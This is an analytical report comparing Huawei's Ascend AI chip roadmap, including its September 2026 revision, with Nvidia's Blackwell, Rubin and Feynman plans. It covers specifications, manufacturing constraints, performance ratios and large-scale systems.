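# Huawei's Ascend 950, 960 and 970 roadmap compared with Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin roadmap

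## What the two companies have promised and delivered

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese manufacturer of telecommunications equipment and phones that has also sold AI processors, under the name Ascend, since 2018. Nvidia is the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the market for training and running AI models. Huawei calls its processors neural processing units (NPUs), but they do the same job as GPUs, performing huge numbers of multiplications and additions on the grids of values that make up a neural network.

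Both companies publish their plans years ahead. Customers need the notice to arrange buildings, power and cooling well before the chips arrive. Huawei announced a three-year plan in September 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Nvidia announced its sequence from Blackwell through Rubin to Feynman in March 2025 and filled in the Rubin figures in January 2026. The two companies' positions are very different, mostly because of who manufactures their chips.

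### Two foundries

Each company designs its chips and pays a foundry, a contract manufacturer, to make them. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, the most advanced foundry. Huawei once used TSMC too. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* traces the first Ascend 910 chip, from 2019, to a TSMC "7 nm"-class process. "7 nm" refers to a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a newer node fits more transistors into the same area and usually saves power.

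In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to foreign foundries that use American equipment, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei turned to SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* bases its forecast of Ascend output on SMIC's capacity.

SMIC faces separate export controls. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the loss of ASML's EUV machines as one of the constraints behind Huawei's programme. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Without them, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several exposures on older equipment, and each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell on a 4 nm-class process and Rubin on a 3 nm-class one.

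Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said when he presented the 2025 plan that mainland China would trail in process nodes for a long time and that Huawei had to plan around the nodes it could get (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). So when Huawei promises to double a chip's speed, it cannot count on a new node, and most of the gain has to come from more silicon per chip, shorter number formats, better memory or a better design.

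### How to read the figures

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished component, which may hold several dies and their memory. Below, "chip" means the package.

Chipmakers quote a chip's peak speed in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations a second. The peak is the rate the chip would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data, and it depends on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4. Shorter numbers are processed faster but are less precise. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so designers attach a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers. Huawei's FP4 figures for the 950 are for MXFP4, an industry standard with blocks of 32 numbers. Nvidia's are for NVFP4, its own variant, which has blocks of 16 and a finer scaling factor. The two FP4 columns are therefore comparable in speed but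 not quite in precision.

Memory has two columns, one for capacity and one for bandwidth. The chips in both plans use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Capacity, in gigabytes, limits how much of a model one chip can hold. Bandwidth, in terabytes a second (TB/s), limits how quickly the processor can read from memory. The last column, interconnect, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

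### Huawei's plan of September 2025

Xu presented four chips in Shanghai on 18 September 2025.

| Chip | Planned date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
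| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

The dates, the speeds and the 950DT's memory figures come from Xu's text. The 950PR's memory figures come from Forrester, and the 970's come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The 960's figures can be checked with arithmetic. Xu said its memory bandwidth would be twice that of the 950 chips, which would make it 8 TB/s, but he also said the 970 would have at least 1.5 times the bandwidth of the 960, and the 970's 14.4 TB/s divided by 1.5 is 9.6 TB/s. The large system Huawei planned around the 960 shares 34,000 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth among 15,488 chips, or about 2.2 TB/s per chip.

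Xu called the 970's specifications unfinished. The general rule was firmer: one release a year, with twice the computing power each time.

The chips in the first two rows have the same speed because they use the same Ascend 950 die. Huawei packages the die with a different kind of memory in each chip because the two stages of answering a question with a language model have different bottlenecks. In the first stage, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt. It can process many words at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic with each piece of the model it fetches from memory, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do that arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it has to fetch the model's active parameters again, along with stored data about the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic per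 byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

By a rough calculation, the 950DT can read its entire 144 GB of memory in 36 milliseconds, while the 950PR needs 80 milliseconds to read its 128 GB. If a model filled the memory and every token required reading all of it, the 950DT could read through the model about 28 times a second and the 950PR about 12. Serving many users together raises total output, because each pass then produces a token for every user, but decode still benefits from higher bandwidth.

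The 950PR, named for prefill and recommendation, carries a cheaper memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0. Huawei sells the chip for prefill, where expensive memory would sit partly idle, and for the recommendation systems of shops and social media. The 950DT, named for decode and training, carries the faster HiZQ 2.0. Training, like decode, needs fast memory and constant exchange between chips. Huawei can presumably decide late how many dies go into each product, which helps a company short of good memory. Epoch AI treats memory supply as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

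### The revision of September 2026

The dates Huawei announced in 2025 stood for at least seven months. Its *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), an April slide deck, still shows the 960 in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later. On 17 September 2026 David Wang, by then the rotating chairman, replaced those dates in a keynote that Huawei lists as "Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation". The figures below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian summary of The Register's report on the speech.

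| Chip | Planned date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei has split the single 960 into two chips, as it did with the 950. The decode and training version, the 960DT, is the clearest improvement in the revised roadmap because it matches the old 960 in every column but is due three quarters earlier. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of the keynote for the outlet DoNews, attributes the earlier date to development running ahead of expectations. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) also puts the gain at nine months.

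It also leaves only about one quarter between the 950DT, which was due in the last quarter of 2026, and its successor, the 960DT, which is twice as fast on paper. Either the 950DT will be Huawei's best training chip only very briefly, or the two will sell side by side while production of the new one builds up. The second seems more likely, if only because the outlets describe different milestones. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports Huawei "launching" the 960DT in the first quarter, while the DoNews report says the chip will be "ready" by then, and neither term necessarily means volume production.

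The 960PR is harder to judge against Huawei's promises because it is a different product from the 960 promised in 2025. Huawei counts it as one quarter early against the original 960 schedule. It has twice the FP4 speed of the original design, which Shilov (2026) put in the headline of *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, but a third less memory and a quarter of the bandwidth. That may be a good trade-off for prefill. A buyer who wanted the all-round 960 for training would be better served by the 960DT, but its FP4 speed has not increased.

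The revised plan raises the 970's FP4 speed from 8 to 14 PFLOPS and its interconnect from 4 to 4.4 TB/s, but lowers its FP8 speed from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS. Memory stays the same. The release date is now given only as "2028", whereas Xu had named the fourth quarter, so it is unclear whether the date has changed. The promise to double computing power each year no longer quite holds in FP8, where the 970 is 1.8 times as fast as the 960 pair. It holds again for the 980, which the 2025 plan did not include.

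A shift towards 4-bit arithmetic is behind these changes. The 950 chips and the 960DT run FP4 at twice the speed of FP8, the gain expected from halving the length of the numbers. The 960PR runs FP4 four times as fast as FP8, and the 970 and 980 nearly four times, so Huawei must be adding hardware that only 4-bit work can use. The headline FP4 figures therefore overstate the gain for anyone who trains in FP8, and how much better the 2026 plan looks than the old one depends on which format is compared.

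### Nvidia's plan

Nvidia's figures are harder to interpret than Huawei's because the company has quoted FP4 speed on several bases. Blackwell's largest advertised numbers assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four neighbouring values in a model are zero, so the chip can skip them and nominally double its speed. Few models have this pattern, so the fair figure is the dense one, which assumes no skipping. For Rubin, Nvidia gives separate figures for training and inference (running a finished model). The inference figure is higher because the chip compresses data as it works, but the benefit depends on the data, so the training figure is the right one to compare with Huawei's.

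The table's data come from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 and GB300 racks, from its January 2026 Rubin launch and, for the last two rows, from its March 2025 roadmap.

| Chip | Date | FP8, dense (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | Announced March 2024 | 5 | 10 dense; 20 with sparsity | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
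| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Second half of 2025 | 5 | 15 dense; 20 with sparsity | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 35 training; 50 inference | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | about 35 | 100 inference | 1 TB | about 32 TB/s | No figure per package |
| Feynman | 2028 | No figure | No figure | "Next-generation" HBM | No figure | No figure |

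The Blackwell rows describe the chips as Nvidia installs them in its liquid-cooled racks. The versions for ordinary eight-chip servers run somewhat slower, so the B200 is sometimes listed at 9 PFLOPS in FP4 and 4.5 in FP8. Nvidia gave Rubin Ultra's FP8 speed and memory bandwidth only for a whole rack of 144 packages, so the table divides those totals by 144.

Blackwell Ultra made the same kind of change that Huawei now plans. Its FP4 speed is 50% higher than the B200's, while its FP8 speed is the same. Nvidia made some of the room for this by cutting back 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI models do not. Nvidia has also raised its specifications between announcement and launch. In March 2025 it announced 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, and by January 2026 the figure was 22 TB/s. Comparing Huawei's newest numbers with Nvidia's older ones would therefore make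 Huawei look more competitive than it is.

Nvidia also renamed its first Rubin rack without removing any hardware from it. In March 2025 it called the rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, counting the two large dies in each of the rack's 72 packages (Vera is the accompanying general-purpose processor). In January 2026 it went back to counting packages, and the rack became the NVL72.

Huawei's own comparison uses the older count. Xu told the Shanghai audience that Huawei's coming system of 8,192 Ascend chips would have 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144. That figure is 8,192 Ascend packages divided by 144 Nvidia dies. Counting packages on both sides gives a ratio of about 114. The higher ratio means only that each Ascend chip does a smaller part of the work.

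The same difficulty affects Rubin Ultra. Nvidia first described its rack as the NVL576, with four dies in each of 144 packages. Counted by package, that rack would be an NVL144, so readers need the document's date as well as the label to identify the machine.

### What had shipped by early December 2026

Of the chips in Huawei's 2025 plan, the 950PR has the clearest evidence of a commercial launch. Huawei introduced it at its 2026 partner conference in China, inside an accelerator card called the Atlas 350. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* described this as the chip's commercial debut. The H20 is slow by Nvidia's standards because Nvidia limited its performance to satisfy US export rules for China. Huawei's April slides already included the Atlas 350.

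Huawei first showed a large Ascend 950 machine in public in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, for the China Securities Journal, described black cabinets holding 1,024 Ascend 950 chips that work as one computer. Huawei calls such a group of linked chips a SuperPoD. It rated this one at 1,000 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4, which agrees with the planned speed per chip. By the September keynote, Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, according to the DoNews report. Huawei gave a count of more than 1,000 SuperPoDs for the previous generation but no count for the Ascend 950.

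It is not certain that those machines contain the 950DT. In 2025 Xu described the largest 950 SuperPoD as a 950DT system, due in the fourth quarter of 2026. But he also said that the 950PR would go into SuperPoD servers, so a 950 SuperPoD in use by September could hold either chip. On 5 June a Huawei vice president, Chen Lin, said that the 950DT would reach Huawei's cloud service later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026). Huawei then set opening dates for a cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters, 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). These reports are consistent with the 950DT arriving on schedule, but they don't show that customers had the chip in quantity by early December, and the cloud dates are only advance announcements.

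Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra were established products by then, and Blackwell Ultra had been shipping since the second half of 2025. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production and promised systems from its partners in the second half of the year. "Full production" means that the chips are being made, and customers have working racks some months later. Rubin and the 950DT are therefore both due to reach customers around the end of 2026.

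Press reports during 2026 said Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks would arrive in 2028, not in the second half of 2027 as originally planned. The reported delay concerns the rack, which holds far more chips and produces far more heat than any earlier Nvidia design, and does not necessarily mean the chip will be late. If the racks do slip to 2028, Huawei's 970 would compete with them in the year Nvidia had planned to introduce Feynman.

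## How far apart the individual chips are

At the end of 2026, Nvidia's best chips are between 2 and 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, depending on the pair of chips, the number format, and whether arithmetic or memory limits the task.

Analysts usually start from total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second (TFLOPS) multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using whichever format gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, reaches 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, reaches 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4, so its TPP is 8,000 in either format, about half the H100's.

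Multiplying by the bit length keeps a maker from raising its score simply by using shorter numbers. A chip still scores higher in FP4 if its FP4 speed is more than twice its FP8 speed. Nvidia's B300 scores 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 in FP8 but 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 in FP4, so its official TPP is 60,000. The score does not account for memory.

### Two analyses that arrive at seventeen

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, compared the best chips each company sold, or planned to sell, in the first half of each year from 2023 to 2029. He compared their TPP and memory bandwidth, using advertised specifications rather than test results. He found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in December 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

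The fivefold gap is easy to reproduce. The bank MUFG lists the B300 at a TPP of 60,000. Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, runs at 752 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 12,032 (752 × 16), a fifth of the B300's. This compares Nvidia's 4-bit speed with Huawei's 16-bit speed, because those give each chip its highest score. With both chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 is 3.3 times as fast. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, made the 16-bit comparison with the slightly older B200 and found a threefold gap.

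The text doesn't name the two chips behind the figure of seventeen, so they have to be inferred. According to an endnote, the Rubin figures draw on September 2025 forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), which the firm published that month, put Rubin at 33.3 PFLOPS of dense FP4. Doubling that for Rubin Ultra and dividing by the Ascend 960's 4 PFLOPS gives 16.7. Dividing Rubin's figure by the Ascend 950's also gives 16.7. But by TPP the 910C would have remained Huawei's best chip until the 960 appeared, and Rubin's lead over the 910C is only 11 times, so the pair is more likely to be Rubin Ultra and the 960.

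McGuire had earlier put the late-2027 gap higher, at 26 times, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from shortly after Huawei announced its 2025 plan. Rubin Ultra's advertised 100 PFLOPS divided by 4 is 25, so the later drop to 17 probably reflects a switch from Nvidia's headline speed to its dense speed.

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculated that Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 (13.5 PFLOPS against 2). The 13.5 figure appears to be the rating for ordinary servers. The rack version is rated at 15 PFLOPS, which would make the ratio 7.5. Epoch AI expected the gap to grow to roughly 17.5 times in 2027. Two pairs of chips would give that ratio. One is Rubin (35 PFLOPS) against the Ascend 950 (2), and the other is a Rubin Ultra with twice Rubin's performance (70 PFLOPS) against the Ascend 960 (4).

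The second pair would sit at the top of Epoch AI's range. Elsewhere in the study, Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to run FP4 at one to two times Rubin's speed, with a median estimate of 38 PFLOPS, which is 9.5 times the Ascend 960's speed.

So the two figures of seventeen times may not describe the same chips, and they aren't independent measurements. Both come from dividing one roadmap by the other, using Huawei's dates from before September 2026. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, repeated the figure to a US Senate committee in June 2026 and gave the current gap as five to eight times. The upper end of that range is close to the ratio of the B300 to the 950, which is 7.5.

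### Whether the Ascend 950 is a step back

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis also noted that the 950's TPP is about a third lower than the older 910C's. It called this an apparent regression and suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make AI chips and that TSMC had made most or even all of the earlier Ascend dies.

Die sizes give the manufacturing explanation some support. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies would at the same defect density. Extending the example to Huawei's die sizes gives yields of about 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm², so each wafer would produce more than three times as many good dies at the smaller size. Real yields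 should be better, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die, but there is still a clear incentive to make dies smaller.

Whether the 950 is a worse chip than the 910C depends on the job. The 910C has no native FP8 or FP4, so a model in either format has to run at the 16-bit rate of 752 TFLOPS. The 950 is 1.3 times as fast in FP8 and 2.7 times as fast in FP4, with 40% less silicon. Huawei says the 950's interconnect is 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's. Some of the smaller die is also used for SIMT hardware, which supports the style of programming that Nvidia's software uses and should make it easier to move programs from Nvidia's chips.

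The 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit work. If 8,000 is the 950's highest score in any format, its 16-bit speed cannot exceed 500 TFLOPS. Memory bandwidth fell from 3.2 TB/s on the 910C to 1.6 TB/s on the 950PR, but rose to 4 TB/s on the 950DT. A developer who still trains in 16 bits has reason to prefer the 910C, but a company serving a 4-bit model has very little reason to.

### The gap after the September 2026 revision

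The 960DT, which is twice as fast as the 950, is now due in early 2027, so it will compete with Rubin for most of that year. The ratios below come from dividing the companies' peak figures, not from either research group. Rubin Ultra's FP4 speed is assumed to be 70 PFLOPS, twice Rubin's dense rate.

| Nvidia chip ÷ Huawei chip | Period | FP4 | FP8 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 ÷ 950DT | End of 2026 | 7.5 | 5 | 2 |
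| Rubin ÷ 950DT | Around the start of 2027 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Rubin ÷ 960DT | From Q1 2027 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 2.3 |
| Rubin ÷ 960PR | From Q3 2027 | 4.4 | 8.75 | 9.2 |
| Rubin Ultra ÷ 960DT | Late 2027 or 2028 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 |
| Rubin Ultra ÷ 970 | 2028 | 5 | 9.7 | 2.2 |

Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed should therefore be about ninefold for most of 2027, rather than seventeenfold. Whether it returns to seventeenfold at the end of the year depends more on Nvidia than on Huawei. If Rubin Ultra arrives on time at twice Rubin's speed, it will be 17.5 times as fast as the 960DT, and the earlier date for Huawei's chip won't change that ratio. If Rubin Ultra slips to 2028, or if Epoch AI's median estimate of 38 PFLOPS is right, the lead will stay at about ninefold.

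Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is much smaller, and may be slightly smaller still in practice. In February, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin* that memory suppliers were having trouble meeting Nvidia's 22 TB/s target. They expected the first Rubin shipments to deliver closer to 20 TB/s, which would be 2.1 times the 960DT's bandwidth.

The 4.4 in the table is the arithmetic figure most favourable to Huawei, but also the least representative. The 960PR reaches it only in FP4, and in FP8 it is no faster than the 960DT. Its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 TB/s, so it must perform about 3,300 operations per byte read from memory to keep its FP4 units busy, compared with about 1,600 for Rubin and 400 for the 960DT. Decode cannot supply that much work per byte, as prefill can, so the 960DT would be up to four times as fast as the 960PR in decode, despite having half its FP4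 speed.

A fairer comparison for the 960PR is Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which is also designed for prefill. Patel and colleagues describe the CPX as a single-die chip with 20 PFLOPS of dense FP4 and 2 TB/s of bandwidth. It would be 2.5 times as fast as the 960PR, with slightly less bandwidth. But Nvidia's prefill plans have been changing, and Chu and colleagues reported that by February 2026 the company was exploring versions with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI likens the 950PR to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which is already on sale and has the same FP4 speed and bandwidth, but is far from Nvidia's best chip.

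Price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT, which is a guess, and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, and the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar. MUFG puts the B300 at $50,000 to $55,000, which would reduce Nvidia's advantage in FP4 speed per dollar to about 2.6 times and put Huawei ahead on bandwidth per dollar.

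### How many years behind

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips can be measured as a ratio of their performance at one moment, or as a lag, the time Huawei takes to reach a level Nvidia has already reached. How the two measures relate depends on how fast Nvidia improves. Its dense FP8 speed rose nearly ninefold, from about 2 PFLOPS with the H100 in 2022 to 17.5 with Rubin in 2026. A company whose new chip matches the H100 in 2026 is about four years behind and has about a ninth of Rubin's speed. If Nvidia slowed down, the ratio of its speed to Huawei's would shrink even if Huawei's lag stayed the same.

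Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will lag Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, based on two comparisons. The 950DT comes four years after the H100 began shipping, but has only half its FP8 speed and comparable memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expected the 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024.

The 960PR now complicates the second pair. At 8 PFLOPS in FP4 it has 80% of the B200's dense speed, or nearly 90% if one uses the B200's server rating of 9, and it is due in the third quarter of 2027. That is "close" after less than three years. But it has only 40% of the B200's FP8 speed and 30% of its bandwidth, so it approaches the B200 in one column of the specification sheet. The lag looks quite different from column to column:

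| Nvidia's level | First Ascend planned to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 (2022) | 960DT, Q1 2027 | 4 to 5 years |
| B200, FP8 (late 2024) | 980, 2029 | 4 to 5 years |
| B200, FP4 (late 2024) | 970, 2028 | 3 to 4 years |
| B200, memory bandwidth (late 2024) | 960DT, Q1 2027 | Just over 2 years |

A reasonable average of these gaps is three to four years, though this understates Huawei's lag in FP8 and overstates it in memory. These estimates assume that Huawei ships on its new dates. On the day of the announcement, Peddie (2026) cautioned in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the new numbers still needed confirmation in a datasheet.

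The 960DT also overtakes Nvidia's H200, with slightly higher TPP (16,000 against 15,800) and twice the bandwidth. The Council on Foreign Relations had not expected Huawei to pass the H200 until the last quarter of 2027.

### More speed without a better node

According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to stay on the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use one only 20% denser. It expects the twofold density gap between SMIC and TSMC to last until 2030.

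Huawei plans to make the 970 3.6 times as fast as the 950 in FP8. After accounting for the 20% gain from density, a factor of three remains. If all of that came from silicon area, the 970 would need about 2,400 mm² of logic, or nearly three dies of the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print (about 850 mm²). Huawei can add that area with larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Larger dies lower the yield. Adding dies avoids that problem, but one assembly failure can then ruin a whole package of good silicon and scarce memory.

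A chip's speed depends on more than its area. Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell to 1.4 times as many processing cores, arithmetic units twice as wide for FP4 and FP8, and a clock 25% faster. Rubin still uses two large dies and has only 60% more transistors than Blackwell. The wider units did not speed up 16-bit arithmetic, which improved only 1.6-fold, and Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. Huawei can also widen its low-precision units and accept higher power draw without a new process node, but it lacks the room that a 3 nm process gives Nvidia to do this alongside other improvements.

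Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, so Huawei's extra dies will mostly keep it from falling further behind.

Huawei's longer-term approach is to stack circuits vertically, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. It splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face through dense copper contacts. The transistors are no smaller, but more of them fit in each square millimetre of chip area, and some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the die. Huawei reports that its first phone chip to use LogicFolding, in 2026, gained 54% in density and 13% in peak clock speed while using 41% less power.

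Stacking is much harder for an AI chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds, which makes the inner layer hard to cool. Yield also suffers, because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, half of stacked pairs of phone dies would be good, but only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would be. This assumes Huawei bonds dies without testing them first. With a different kind of bonding machine, it could test and sort them beforehand and avoid most of the loss.

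Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until the 990 in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will reportedly also stack logic, on a 1.6 nm-class process. If both of its layers use that process, it will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, against about 137 million for the Ascend 970. Stacking would then widen Nvidia's density lead from two times to nearly four times before Huawei's AI chips use it.

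### Peak speed and working speed

Each ratio so far is one chip's advertised peak divided by another's. No chip sustains its peak, and the evidence suggests that Ascend chips fall further short of theirs than Nvidia's do.

The most cited figure comes from researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations cites this comparison with the H100 in its main text but with the H200 in an appendix. The two Nvidia chips have the same TPP and differ in memory, so the discrepancy matters little for arithmetic.

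A bigger uncertainty is what the 60% is a percentage of. Blablová and Rahman took it as 60% of the H100's peak, which would be 593 TFLOPS, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. That would make the 910C more efficient than the H100, which reached only 70 to 75% of its peak in SemiAnalysis trials cited in the same article. It seems more natural to read DeepSeek's figure as 60% of the H100's working speed. The 910C would then reach 420 to 450 TFLOPS, a little under 60% of its peak, making it about four-fifths as efficient as the H100. If the same shortfall applied to the 960DT, Rubin's ninefold lead would become elevenfold, but nobody has shown that it will.

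Software accounts for part of the shortfall. Nvidia's CUDA, the tools developers use to program its chips, dates from 2007, more than ten years before Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers quoted by Blablová and Rahman's sources complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help large customers move their code. Software can make a large difference to speed even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, a larger difference than most hardware generations deliver.

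Training is harder because thousands of chips have to run together for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. That attempt involved older chips and only one developer. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware as early as January 2024, so training on Chinese chips is possible, but cost and reliability are obstacles at large scale. Huawei has since opened much of CANN's code and is connecting it to PyTorch and other standard tools.

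None of the comparisons above includes an independent test of the 950. At its launch, the Atlas 350 card was claimed to be nearly three times as fast as Nvidia's H20. That is close to the difference in specifications, since the 950PR's TPP is 3.3 times the H20's 2,400. But the H20 should be faster in decode, because it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s. A more demanding test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips, according to DIGITIMES.

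## Whether larger systems make up for weaker chips

Huawei accepts that its chips are slower and argues that buyers should compare whole systems instead. In his 2025 speech, Xu argued that China will keep lagging in process nodes, but that AI work can be divided among many chips and a fast enough network lets thousands of them act as one machine. By his reasoning, a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

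Few people dispute the first premise. The second is also true, and Nvidia's customers split their models across chips too. But chips that share a job have to keep exchanging intermediate results, and they do no useful arithmetic while they wait. The argument therefore depends on the network between the chips. Huawei began developing its own network, UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese), in 2019, and Xu said it did so because it lacked advanced process nodes.

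### The systems Huawei planned in 2025

Xu announced two generations of SuperPoD, along with SuperClusters that join many SuperPoDs. The table compares his SuperPoD figures with those for one Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, calculated as 72 times the dense figures for a single Rubin chip.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Nvidia Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned date | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 | Second half of 2026 |
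| Chips | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 15,488 Ascend 960 | 72 Rubin |
| Cabinets | 160 | 220 | 1 |
| Floor space | 1,000 m² | 2,200 m² | No figure |
| FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 30 EFLOPS | 1.26 EFLOPS |
| FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 60 EFLOPS | 2.52 EFLOPS |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1,152 TB | 4,460 TB | 21 TB |

One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. A fifth of Huawei's cabinets hold only networking equipment.

### Huawei's claim of 6.7 times the computing power

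Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, the earlier name for the Rubin rack. Dividing the SuperPoD's 8 EFLOPS by 6.7 gives 1.2 EFLOPS for the rack, so he was comparing FP8 speeds. His claim is roughly right, though the ratio is 6.5 with Nvidia's newer figures.

Counted by package, Huawei uses about 114 times as many chips as Nvidia to get 6.7 times the speed. By Huawei's own figures, then, one Rubin is as fast as about 17 Ascend 950s in FP8.

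The comparison is also between 160 Huawei cabinets and one Nvidia rack. Nvidia customers who need more can buy several racks, and seven Rubin racks would exceed the SuperPoD's FP8 speed. Per cabinet, Nvidia's system is about 25 times as fast. Huawei's ratio does reflect how large a group of chips shares each maker's fastest network, but that matters only for work that needs so large a group.

Xu understated the SuperPoD's memory advantage. He claimed 15 times the NVL144's capacity, which implies about 77 TB for the Nvidia rack, so his figure for the rack must include the ordinary memory attached to its CPUs. The SuperPoD has about 56 times as much high-bandwidth memory as the rack.

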